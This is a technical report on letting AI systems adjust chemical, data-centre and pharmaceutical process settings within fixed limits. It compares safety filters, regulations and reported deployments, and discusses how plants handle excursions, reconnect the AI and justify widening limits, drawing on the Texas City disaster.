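Yin and colleagues tested three filters on a simulated system of four linked water tanks. A conventional controller, with random noise added to its commands, adjusted the flows, and the water levels had to stay between 0 and 20 units. Each test consisted of 100 runs. The levels never left this range with any of the three filters, but without a filter they were outside it in 2% of time steps at low noise and 49% at the highest noise level.

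The conventional predictive filter did worse on other simulated systems. In the noisiest tests of a pole balanced on a cart, its calculation had no solution and it stopped working. In one test with less noise, where the cart had to follow a moving target, the system broke limits in 68% of steps with the filter and 23% without it. The filter used a linear approximation of a nonlinear system. A filter with a poor model can therefore be worse than none, and plant staff should compare performance with and without the filter in simulation before relying on it.

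The researchers' own filter learned its parameters by trial and error and recorded no violations in any of the tests. They also give a mathematical check that can certify the filter as safe, but it requires the system's equations, which the filter was designed to work without. The check also assumes that the filter solves its calculation exactly, whereas in use the filter stops after a fixed number of steps, such as ten. For a reactor with accurate equations, the learned filter's main advantage would be speed, which hardly matters when the setpoint moves once an hour.

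Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that a safety filter can enforce the limit but still make a stable system cycle endlessly or settle at an unwanted point. They tuned the controller and the filter together, which removed some of these unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle-avoidance problems. For a regulated plant, this means validating the AI system and the filter together, because each behaves differently on its own.

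Language models need a similar barrier because their proposals carry no guarantee. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) concerns machines that process a continuous sheet of material. Each change the model suggests must first pass a simulation that checks operating limits and rates of change. This check also rejects changes that satisfy the limits but make control worse. *From Detection to Action* (2026) deals with plants that have developed a fault. Its checks are mostly rule-based and cover interlocks, recovery time, overshoot and valve wear. A rejected proposal goes back with the reason so that the system can revise it.

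Fixed limits are the simplest method and have the strongest evidence. Joo and Kim's gateway used them on real equipment, while Yin and colleagues tested their filters only in simulation. A plant could reasonably start with fixed limits on range, step and cumulative change, and add a filter only if those limits prove too restrictive.

### Official requirements

In voluntary guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants set safe operating bounds for the AI system and thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI control. They also recommend logging the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. The agencies say testing should begin on separate equipment and move to the production system only after enough work elsewhere.

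The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network without giving outside systems persistent access to it. This recommendation is difficult to follow in closed-loop control, because an AI system outside the network needs some way in to change a setpoint. One reasonable compromise is a gateway that accepts one kind of request, for one setpoint. Another is to run the AI system inside the control network.

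The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets binding rules for machines and will replace the current Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It protects people and property, not product quality. Its definition of machinery is broad enough that a tank with a motor-driven stirrer could qualify.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of a machine's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this includes changes during a learning phase. For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with some autonomy, the control system must:

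- keep the machine within its defined task and movement space
- allow people to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe
- record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and keep the data for a year.

The manufacturer must also enable a log of interventions and safety software versions that covers the five years after each upload. A safety component that relies on machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour must undergo a stricter conformity assessment. This could apply to a learned filter that protected workers from a runaway reaction. The fixed rule ΔT ≤ 0.2(77 − T) would avoid the stricter assessment, which is a practical reason to use it.

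A later law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes how the EU's AI rules apply to machines. It has been in force since 27 July 2026 and requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments, and that the existing safety requirements still apply in full while AI standards are missing.

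According to the Omnibus's introductory text, an AI system intended solely for performance optimisation does not fulfil a safety function. An AI system that only chooses the reactor's setpoint would fit that description. But the test depends on the purpose the supplier states, and an optimiser can create a hazard it was never meant to control. That case falls under the machinery regulation's general rule that errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

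### Faults that pass every check

A gateway enforces the limit it has, even if that limit is wrong. Suppose a new supplier's material starts to form the impurity at 75 °C. The clamp and the filter would still hold the reactor below 77 °C, but the plant could make one bad batch after another. A filter also does not enforce limits that nobody programmed into it. In a drone-tracking test in the Koopman study, one filtered controller never broke the limits that the filter protected, but it broke others in 12.6% of steps.

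False readings also defeat the checks. If the thermometer reads 4 °C low, the contents are at 76 °C when the display shows 72 °C, but the filter still calculates a margin of 5 °C and allows a rise of 1 °C. When the display shows 77 °C, the contents are at 81 °C. A second thermometer helps only if it is unlikely to fail in the same way, so two instruments of the same age from the same supplier are a poor choice.

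A series of permitted moves can also do harm. An AI system could raise the setpoint by 2 °C one hour and lower it by 2 °C the next, repeatedly, without reaching the cap on net change. Over eight hours the setpoint would move a total of 16 °C, and the repeated heating and cooling could make batches inconsistent. Engineers could add a cap on total movement, but only if they thought of this pattern beforehand. The mirror-coating machine has the same weakness, because its safety layer has no model of the coating process. The researchers therefore judge the finished mirror separately, by measuring how well it reflects X-rays.

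## What have plants reported when AI or operators adjust settings within limits?

Companies that let an AI system adjust a working plant within limits have mostly reported energy savings. They have published much less about the limits, but there is enough detail on four deployments to compare them.

A reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and error which actions score best, has controlled part of a distillation column in Japan since 2022. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, described the project at a conference held by its supplier, Yokogawa. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's article on the talk, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes AI control of cooling at Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*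 (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a similar system at two sites, done with Trane, a building-controls supplier. In November 2026, Evonik described a system that advises operators at chemical plants in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium.

| | ENEOS Materials column | Google data centres | Two Trane sites | Evonik Oxeno plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI could move | Two valves | Cooling equipment settings | 12 chiller settings and on/off switches | Nothing directly |
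| Limits | Liquid level within 5% of target; others not stated | Deliberately narrow; values not stated | 59 on actions, 24 on measured results | Not stated |
| Who set them | Not stated | Data-centre operators | Facility managers, Trane and the researchers | Not stated |
| Enforcement | Rule-based limits, alarms and interlocks | One check in the cloud, another on site | Software filter, then the site's own safety checks | The operator's judgement |
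| Did a person approve each move? | For six months, then no | At first, but not by 2018 | No | Yes |
| Duration | More than four years | Nine months of results | Three months per site | Not stated |
| Result | About 40% less steam | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | 9% and 13% less energy | About 6% less steam per unit of product |
| Compared with | Manual control | Past performance | A tuned conventional controller | Not stated |

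### A distillation column in Japan

The ENEOS Materials column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. Waste heat and steam supply the energy. Conventional controllers could not hold the liquid level steady while making full use of the waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the company chose this task because ordinary automation had not solved it.

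Engineers trained the AI on a simulator, then checked its decisions against past and live plant data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over manually during that time, and no product fell outside its specification.

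Operators could disconnect the AI at any time, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during those 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop it. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. A fallback state protects a plant less well if operators think they need permission to use it, so the procedure should state that they can use it without asking.

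The staff said the model works within 5% of the target level, and they hoped to narrow this to about 2%. Sakura also mentioned rule-based limits on the AI but gave no values. JSR, which owned the plant during the first test, was responsible for evaluating safety, and Yokogawa built the AI system.

Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, after a test of almost a year. According to a footnote, the baseline is the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the steam used by the whole plant. The comparison also does not show how much of the saving a better conventional controller could have achieved, although the staff say they had tried to automate the valves and failed. Still, the test covered seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C, and chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

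Yokogawa has since installed several coordinated AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where a solvent called an amine removes acid gases from natural gas. The agents control the process directly, and the plant's existing control system provides the safety functions. Yokogawa (2025) reported that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. These were initial results from an ongoing evaluation, and Yokogawa did not state the agents' operating limits or the baseline for the reductions.

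### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google (2016) reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. This first system made recommendations that operators carried out themselves. The operators found that this took too much effort and asked for an automatic version.

By 2018, Google's AI was changing the cooling settings itself, using new sensor readings every five minutes. The software discarded actions whose results it could not predict with confidence and checked the rest against the operators' limits. The local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own limits. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability, and planned to widen the range later. *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes incremental changes to airflow within guardrails at Equinix, another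 data-centre company.

Google's energy savings per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, compared with the data centres' own past performance. Gamble and Gao used a twelve-month average, which evens out seasonal differences, but any savings from repairs or new equipment since the baseline period would also look like savings from AI.

Luo and colleagues made a much better comparison at two sites, a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and the conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the savings of 9% and 13% did not come from replacing a badly adjusted one.

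Those savings might not hold all year, because the AI did best in cool weather and at low demand, when the equipment had spare capacity and could be run in more ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two live experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

#### Writing down the limits

Luo and colleagues also give the most detail about the limits. Every five minutes, their software generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the limits on actions. It removed those it predicted would break a limit on a measured result, such as a temperature. It then usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another to learn. The software could guarantee that its actions stayed within limits, but keeping results within limits depended on its predictions, and the researchers accepted a small number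 of violations.

The facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in a form software could use. Some combinations of their limits left no permitted action. Other limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too, and the researchers worked with Trane to correct them.

Mistakes like these would be expensive in a medicines plant, because every breach of an approved limit needs attention, even if the limit was wrong. Before the quality unit approves an envelope, engineers should check a year of ordinary production data against it. If the existing controller often went outside the proposed limits, either the limits are wrong or the plant has an unnoticed problem.

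The researchers also retrained the AI every day during the tests and fixed faults in its software. Savings grew over time, but Luo and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from learning, the fixes or cooler autumn weather. A plant that freezes its model after validation might not get the same savings.

### Spending the safety margin

Evonik Oxeno's system, called COMPAS, helps operators separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of similar hydrocarbons. The company simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results. A simulation can take hours, but the AI models take seconds to recommend an efficient way to run the plant. Operators see the recommendation on a dashboard and decide what to do.

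Much of the saving seems to come from reducing the safety margin. Evonik explains that plants like these often run with a margin to be sure of meeting the product specification, and that this margin uses extra energy. COMPAS looks for the operating point that balances meeting the specification against saving energy. The equivalent in the reactor would be running closer to the impurity limit to save steam.

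Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and more than 8.8% less CO₂ in the first applications. Its figure of 9–18% is an estimate of what the system might save in the long term. With these savings, more product will fail its specification unless the old margin was larger than necessary. Comparing the failure rate before and after would show whether this happened, but Evonik does not give one.

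### Adjustments by people in medicines plants

In medicine manufacturing, chromatography is the closest comparison in which human operators adjust the settings. The plant pumps a protein solution through a column of resin beads to separate the protein from impurities. The load is the amount of protein that operators put on the column per unit of resin.

*A Case Study In Continuous Process Verification* (Hirsh, 2025) describes a plant that makes a therapeutic protein in bacteria. Its operators have been collecting only a narrow part of the output from a purification column to keep out bacterial proteins, which wastes product. They decide to load the column more lightly, which should separate the proteins better and let them collect a wider part of the output. The new load is at the lower end of the range registered with the regulator, so Hirsh concludes that the plant needs neither a regulatory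 variation nor change control. The plant tracks impurities, purity and yield in the following batches to see whether the change works.

Hirsh calls this scenario hypothetical and reports no results. It helps explain the rule, but it does not show that a plant has done this and satisfied an inspector. The plan also changes two settings, the load and the part of the output that operators collect, so the registered space has to cover the combination. Hirsh's conclusion about change control is looser than ICH's guideline on quality systems, which asks companies to evaluate even changes inside a design space through their own system.

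The example also shows that a permitted adjustment may not be worth making. If operators cut the load by a third, they have to run the column one and a half times as often to process the same amount of protein. Hirsh lists the extra time, cleaning agents and opportunities for error among the drawbacks.

Some companies adjust chromatography this way. Cytiva, a resin supplier, interviewed nine manufacturers for *Quality by design in biotherapeutics purification*. Seven had seen differences in resin affect purification, but only two adjusted their settings to compensate. Most used fixed settings or set acceptable ranges.

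In the usual method, staff test each new lot of resin with the product once in the resin's lifetime and feed the result into a model, which predicts suitable settings for that lot. Cytiva cites an example from the drug maker Biogen, Aono and colleagues' *Mitigation of chromatography adsorbent lot performance variability* (2013). The test measures how long the resin holds back the protein, and staff use the result to adjust the salt solutions that wash the protein through the column. Aono and colleagues explain that suppliers may not be able to make resin consistently enough for difficult separations, which supports the technical case for adjusting settings within a design space. Cytiva does not say what approvals the adjustments needed.

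The drug maker Merck has used AI to adjust the chillers that supply cold water to its site in West Point, Pennsylvania. The AI does not adjust the vaccine processes. Phaidra, which supplied the AI, reports in *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) that it saved 16.2% of energy in a month-long trial at one of four chiller plants, where staff reviewed each recommendation. Results were weaker once the AI controlled all four plants directly, but Phaidra gives no figure for them. By the end of 2022, the AI was in control 84% of the time on average. Phaidra does not mention validation or change control.

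### How far to trust the savings

Most of these figures come from companies that sell or use the systems, and most compare one period with another. Suppose a plant used 100 units of steam last year and 80 this year with AI. If milder weather alone would have cut steam use to 90, the AI saved 10 units out of 90, or 11%, not the 20% the plant might report.

Companies also have little reason to publish failures. If ten plants tried a system that saved nothing, and each measured its saving with a standard error of five percentage points, the best of the ten results would be, on average, a saving of about 8%. Selective publication could explain a figure as small as Evonik's, but it is unlikely to explain a 40% cut in steam.

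Independent reviewers have similar doubts. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on heating and cooling in buildings. They found few field demonstrations and called for better experimental methods and more attention to costs and labour. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings in data centres are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

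The alternating-day tests by Luo and colleagues are the best evidence that AI can save energy within limits. A chemical or pharmaceutical plant could run a similar test by alternating between AI control and fixed settings, with enough time after each switch for the process to settle.

### Did the limits prevent any harm?

A good safety record does not show that the limits worked, because the AI may never have proposed a harmful move. Yokogawa, Google and Evonik describe their safeguards or approval steps but do not report how many moves these blocked. Luo and colleagues report that the AI kept measured results within limits about as often as the conventional controller did. This is reassuring about the AI but does not show what would have happened without the limits.

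The records also cover too little time to judge rare events well. Sakura said the ENEOS Materials system had run for more than four years without problems related to the model. Four years without such a problem is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 0.75 problems a year.

Engineers could test whether the limits are useful, without removing them from a working plant, by running the moves that the gateway refused through a simulator. If many of those moves would have spoiled a batch, the limits were useful. If none would have, the limits may be tighter than they need to be, or the simulator may not model the danger.

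### Has any plant avoided re-qualification?

None of these cases documents AI adjusting a drug manufacturing process without re-qualification. The ENEOS Materials column and the cooling systems do not make medicines, and Merck's chillers only support production. Hirsh's plant avoids a regulatory variation, but it is hypothetical.

The closest claim is Yokogawa's 2023 statement that the same AI model could remain in use after ENEOS Materials modified its plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to Yokogawa's interview with the staff, a new version of the model started up in April 2022, apparently after the same shutdown. Both could be true if the old version still worked and the engineers chose to improve it. But Yokogawa does not describe what the plant tested again, so its claim is about the model's robustness, not re-qualification.

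The machine maker Sumitomo (SHI) Demag told Interplas Insights that changing machine settings to correct a defect in medical moulding triggers re-validation. Its UK managing director called machine learning that alters a validated process "a long way off". But the company already sells control software that adjusts moulding machines within a band set by the user, which suggests that the main obstacle is proof and approval.

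To document a saving, a medicines plant would have to publish its change-control records and the cost of building the envelope. Multiplying the number of AI adjustments by the cost of a change request would not measure the saving, because without an envelope the reactor's owner would leave the setpoint at 70 °C rather than file a request for every two-degree move. The fair comparison is with a plant that never adjusts, so the benefit to measure is the improvement in yield, energy use or consistency from the adjustments.

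## What happens when a limit is crossed?

After an excursion, plant staff make the process safe, decide what to do with the product, and only then consider giving control back to the AI system. How much work this takes depends on what went wrong. The gateway, the program that checks the AI system's requests, may have refused a request before anything changed. The process may have briefly passed its operating limit, or gone beyond the process limit, where the product can fail. Or an instrument may have stopped working, so nobody knows whether the process is within its limits.

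### The reactor, minute by minute

If the AI system requests 79 °C, the gateway rejects the request and the batch continues at its existing setpoint. The process has not left its limits, so the plant has no excursion to investigate. The plant logs the rejection, and the AI system keeps its access.

A real excursion could start with a steam valve that sticks partly open while the setpoint is 75 °C. The times below are illustrative.

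| Time | Thermometer reading | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | 77 °C | An alarm sounds. The gateway withdraws the AI system's write access and sends the fallback setpoint of 70 °C |
| 10:20 | 78.5 °C | Operators mark the batch for assessment |
| 10:26 | 80 °C | An interlock closes a second steam valve and starts full cooling. The quality unit holds the batch |
| 10:30 | 82 °C | The temperature peaks |
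| 10:36 | 80 °C | The reading falls back through the process limit |

At 77 °C, withdrawing the AI system's write access is not enough, because the controller would keep the last setpoint it received. Something also has to send the controller a setpoint of 70 °C. In this case even that does not help, because the valve no longer responds to the controller. Disconnecting the AI system removes only one possible cause of the alarm, so an operator still has to respond to it.

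Half of the 3 °C guard band allows for a thermometer that reads too low, so at a reading of 78.5 °C the contents could already be at 80 °C. The independent safety system does not have to act, because it cuts off the heat at 90 °C.

Normal overshoot of up to 1.5 °C could also trigger the 77 °C alarm whenever the AI system chose a setpoint above 75.5 °C. The plant could add a short delay to the alarm if its heating trials had shown that this overshoot was harmless.

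The plant validated the fallback temperature of 70 °C only for whole batches, but this batch ran at 75 °C for part of the reaction and would finish at 70 °C. Development work should cover that switch, including how much longer the batch then needs.

If the thermometer fails completely, the controller has no reading to compare with the setpoint, so it cannot hold 70 °C either. The fallback then needs a second thermometer or a tested way to cool the tank without a thermometer. A false but believable reading is more dangerous because it doesn't set off an alarm.

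### What happens to the batch

A medicines plant records the excursion as a deviation, a departure from an approved procedure or limit. Investigators work out what happened, why, and whether it affected other batches. The quality unit then decides what to do with the product.

They can estimate the damage to this batch. In the earlier example, impurity grew by 0.02 percentage points per minute at 82 °C, and a batch failed at 0.50%. Ten minutes above 80 °C would therefore add at most 0.20 percentage points. If the batch would otherwise have finished at 0.20%, it would finish at no more than 0.40% and pass.

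The estimate depends on the thermometer being accurate, though. Impurity grew ten times as fast at 82 °C as at 77 °C, and if that trend continues, another 1.5 °C would double the rate. If the thermometer read 1.5 °C low, the same ten minutes could add 0.40 percentage points and take the batch to 0.60%. The investigators should check the thermometer before they rely on the calculation. They should also measure the impurity in the laboratory and look for by-products that the usual test would miss.

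Some companies use real-time release testing, which judges quality from measurements made during production. If those results fail or head towards failure, the European Medicines Agency says that the company should not, in principle, use end-product testing instead. End-product testing covers only a small sample, which is a poor reason to overrule thousands of in-line measurements. The agency says the company should investigate and base its decision about the batch on what it finds.

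For cases where the instrument instead breaks down and produces no result, ICH expects the licence application to propose another way of testing or monitoring, which may include end-product testing. The plant handles the breakdown as a deviation, and inspectors may examine how it did so.

This distinction gives staff a reason to blame the analyser for an unwelcome result. The plant should require separate evidence of a fault, such as a failed calibration check, before it discards a reading.

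Slow drift can affect many batches. If a monthly calibration shows that the thermometer has been reading low, nobody knows when in the past month the error began. At two batches a week, the investigators may have to review eight or nine batches.

### Diverting part of a batch

In a batch reactor, good and bad material mix, so crossing a limit affects the whole batch. In continuous manufacturing, material flows through the equipment, so the plant can divert the affected part. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023), companies should decide in advance what starts a diversion, what ends it, and when they may collect product again. The diverted portion should include a margin for uncertainty about how material spreads through the equipment.

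ICH illustrates this with a feeder that supplies a drug to a blender. The drug concentration must stay between 90% and 110% of the intended value. Mixing smooths out short disturbances, so a feed rate 20% too high or too low does no harm if it lasts less than 90 seconds. The company in the example sets its limit at 80 seconds.

A simple model of a well-mixed blender shows why duration matters. With the mixing time chosen to match ICH's 90-second figure, a feed rate 20% too high for t seconds raises the concentration by about:

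excess = 20 × (1 − e^(−t/130)) %

| Disturbance | Highest excess in the model | Response in the ICH example |
|---|---|---|
| One spike of 40 seconds | 5% | Keep collecting; no investigation |
| One spike of 300 seconds | 18% | Divert the affected material; investigate if needed |
| Repeated spikes of 40 seconds | Above 10% on the third spike, if they are 30 seconds apart | Watch closely, divert when a criterion fails, and investigate |

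The company does not need to investigate a single short spike because it studied such disturbances during development and knows their effect. Repeated spikes are a different problem because each one arrives before the blender has recovered from the last, even though each is within the limit on size and duration. ICH suggests that companies could also limit how often disturbances occur. Such a limit would be useful for an AI system, which could cause many small disturbances in a short time.

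Averaging over a whole run can hide an excursion. Over eight hours, the 300-second spike raises the average feed rate by only about 0.2%. The European Medicines Agency therefore wants companies to average over intervals that suit the speed of the process. It also suggests comparing the amount diverted with the amount collected in each batch. If that proportion rose after an AI system took over, the system would be wasting product even if every tablet sold was good.

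### What a nuclear plant must do

US nuclear rules leave the plant's owner less discretion. *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (10 CFR, eCFR) requires the owner to shut down a reactor if it exceeds a safety limit. The owner must also notify the NRC, review the event, and record its cause and the basis for the steps taken to prevent another. The reactor may not restart until the NRC authorises it.

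The licence also sets limiting conditions for operation, which specify the minimum equipment or performance needed to run safely. A reactor can break one of these conditions while its temperature and pressure are normal, for example when a required pump is out of service. The owner must then either shut the reactor down or follow a remedy in the technical specifications until the plant meets the condition again. If an automatic safety system fails to work as required, the owner must take appropriate action, which may include a shutdown, and notify the NRC.

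The strict response to an exceeded safety limit makes sense because the limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an NRC training example, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and the licence limit is the same. Above that pressure, the plant is operating outside the conditions the analysis covers.

Shutting down is not always the safest response. For plants that reprocess nuclear fuel, the rule does not require a shutdown that would further reduce the margin of safety. A chemical reactor can pose the same problem, since sudden cooling may stop the reaction while unreacted chemicals are still in the tank. The fallback state therefore needs its own safety analysis.

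The NRC's September proposal would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the same presidential order covered the use of government test data in licence applications, not event reporting.

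### Giving control back to the AI system

The gateway should keep the AI system disconnected until an authorised person reconnects it. If access returned as soon as the reading fell to 76.9 °C, the system could raise the temperature and trigger the alarm again.

Müller and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for AI systems that keep learning. When a limit is breached, the learning stops and a person is called in. Simple rules or a stable version of the model can take over until staff restart the AI. Müller and colleagues expect written procedures and qualified staff, but do not say who should authorise the restart.

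A plant could decide who may restore the AI's access based on the type of excursion. A shift supervisor might restore it after a brief excursion past an operating limit if the cause is known and the approved procedure covers it. If the excursion went past the process limit or nobody can explain it, the quality unit should decide. Safety engineers should also have to approve if an interlock or the safety system acted.

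Before anyone reconnects the AI system to the reactor, engineers need to repair and test the steam valve, compare the thermometer with a reference, and label the data from the excursion. A stuck valve caused the temperature rise that morning, and a model trained on the unlabelled data could learn the wrong effect of its setpoint changes. The AI system could then make recommendations for a few batches before it controls the setpoint again.

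Restoring the AI system should not take so much work that operators hesitate to disconnect it. If every disconnection led to a week of meetings, they might wait too long.

### When the process itself is in doubt

Most excursions do not undermine the evidence behind the process. The stuck valve is an equipment fault, and repairing it does not change the evidence on temperature and impurity. Staff may have to re-qualify the valve, but they have no reason to repeat the validation batches.

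An event that contradicts the evidence for the limits puts the qualification of the process in doubt. For example, a batch might fail even though every setting stayed within its limits. Or the temperature might overshoot by 2.5 °C with working equipment, when the heating trials found an overshoot of at most 1.5 °C. The guard band would then be too small. An excursion with no identifiable cause is also serious, because nobody can say whether it will happen again.

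Batch failures may cast doubt on only part of the envelope. If batches fail at 76 °C but not at 70 °C, the plant can confine the AI system to lower temperatures while it collects new evidence. If batches also start to fail at 70 °C, the fallback state is no longer safe for the product and the plant has to stop production.

The number of excursions matters even if each has an ordinary explanation. Suppose the plant expected one in every 100 batches and had three in the last 20. If the expectation were right and the excursions were independent, the chance of seeing three or more would be about one in 1,000. Something has probably changed, and widening the limit would need separate evidence.

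### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower during startup. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that crews had been exceeding the tower's limits for years.

The written procedure told operators to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet. The level transmitter could not measure anything above about 9 feet. For CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), investigators examined computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the one that ended in the explosion. They found that:

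- the liquid rose above the transmitter's range in 15 start-ups, and stayed there for more than an hour in eight
- the pressure exceeded its alarm limit in 14
- the level exceeded the high-level alarm limit 65 times, for a total of more than 50 hours
- only one start-up stayed within both the transmitter's range and the pressure limits.

BP did not treat any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigate them. Managers had access to the records, but engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they were unaware of the deviations.

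The operators ran the tower high because they knew that losing the liquid level could damage the furnace, but they did not know the danger of overfilling. BP's policy required a management-of-change review before anyone intentionally ran a system outside its safe limits, but managers let operators change or skip steps in the procedure without that review.

Fourteen earlier start-ups at Texas City had gone above the transmitter's range without a disaster, which may have been reassuring. An AI model trained on those records would have learned that overfilling the tower was normal. But even if every start-up had carried the same risk, 14 without a disaster would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about one in five per start-up. The short feeder disturbances that ICH describes need no investigation because someone has already studied their effects, whereas nobody had studied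 the effects of overfilling the tower at Texas City.

A faulty measurement also contributed to the accident. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the display showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. The reading had been falling all morning, and the operator at the control board believed it because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, but operators did not know the level at which it should have gone off, which made the failure harder to recognise.

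The operators could have checked the level without either instrument by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. Liquid had been entering for three hours while none left for storage. The procedure did not require this calculation or explain how to do it. *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005) reports that CSB investigators also concluded that the tower should not have been started with its level indicator, level alarm and a control valve already faulty. A plant with an AI system also needs a rule that no batch starts when an instrument that the limits depend on is not working.

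BP said afterwards that following the procedure would have prevented the explosion. That is probably true, but the CSB found that managers had certified the procedure as up to date every year while operators routinely worked differently.

### Repeated refusals

Refused requests can warn a plant earlier than excursions, because the process is still within its limits. One refusal may mean little, but if the AI system requests more than 77 °C on most batches, something may have changed. The raw material may be reacting more slowly, deposits may be building up on the tank wall, or an analyser may have drifted. The AI model may also be wrong, or the limit may be tighter than necessary.

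Engineers should group repeated requests before counting them. If an AI system requests 79 °C every hour for eight hours, it is probably responding to one problem. The direction of the requests also matters. At Texas City, the tower spent more than 50 hours above its high-level alarm limit and about five below its low-level one, so the records contained clear evidence that operators were running it high.

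Müller and colleagues recommend training staff to recognise how a model behaves when it reaches its boundaries, so that they can tell expected learning from suspicious changes. Staff also need more than the log of refused requests, because a predictive controller that includes the limit in its own calculation may never make a request that the gateway refuses. It will hold the reactor at 77 °C, batch after batch, and the log will stay empty. The plant should therefore record how long the process spends at each limit as well as how many requests the gateway refuses.

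## Who may redraw the limits, and on what evidence?

If the reactor runs at 77 °C in most batches, its engineers will probably ask for a higher limit. The plant's records can show that the limit slows production or lowers yield, but they cannot show that 78 °C is acceptable, because even a hundred good batches at 77 °C include none at 78 °C. To widen a limit, a plant needs evidence from conditions outside that limit. A batch that passed after ten minutes above 80 °C isn't enough, because it doesn't show that a whole batch can run there.

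### Why widening needs more proof than tightening

The evidence for a range also covers any tighter range inside it. A mock example in ICH Q12's annexes, which the European Medicines Agency publishes, involves a company that has studied only drug particles of 20–50 µm (thousandths of a millimetre) going into the blender. The company may tighten that range with a low-level notification, but it needs the regulator's prior approval to widen it, because nobody knows how other sizes would affect the evenness of the blend or how the tablet dissolves.

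A second company has tested particles of 5–200 µm in designed experiments and found that the blend stayed even and size had no effect on dissolution. It needs only a moderate notification to widen its range further. It has no data beyond 200 µm either, so the lighter requirement depends on understanding how size affects the product. That is reasonable when the results barely change across the tested range, but it would be risky if they had started to worsen near its edge.

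FDA's *Q12 Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2021) gives the American equivalents. Prior approval means the company waits for FDA's decision. A moderate notification generally lets the company ship product 30 days after FDA receives the submission, unless FDA objects. A low-level notification can take effect at once or go into the annual report.

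The antibody example adds limits on a chromatography step, where the company's studies covered the acidity of the protein solution and the age of the resin:

| Approved limit | Proposed change | What the company must do | ICH's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles of 20–50 µm | Widen | Get prior approval | Effect outside the range is unknown |
| Particles of 5–200 µm | Widen | Send a moderate notification | Studies have reduced the uncertainty |
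| Either particle range | Tighten | Send a low-level notification | Low risk |
| pH of 4.5–5.5 | Go above 5.5 | Get prior approval | High risk |
| pH of 4.5–5.5 | Go below 4.5 | Send a moderate notification | Moderate risk |
| Resin used for up to 100 cycles | Allow more cycles | Send a low-level notification | A validation study already under way tests older resin |

The upper and lower limits of a range can therefore need different treatment. Raising the reactor's upper temperature limit brings the process closer to conditions that form the impurity. Lowering the lower limit might have little effect on quality, but safety engineers would still have to check it.

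Tightening a limit can also be a sign of trouble. In another of the annexes' examples, a company may narrow the acceptance limits of a purity test with a low-level notification, but only if the change does not follow an unexpected event in manufacturing, such as a new impurity. If a plant lowers its limit to 74 °C because batches failed at 76 °C, its original evidence was wrong, and it should recheck whatever else it concluded from that evidence.

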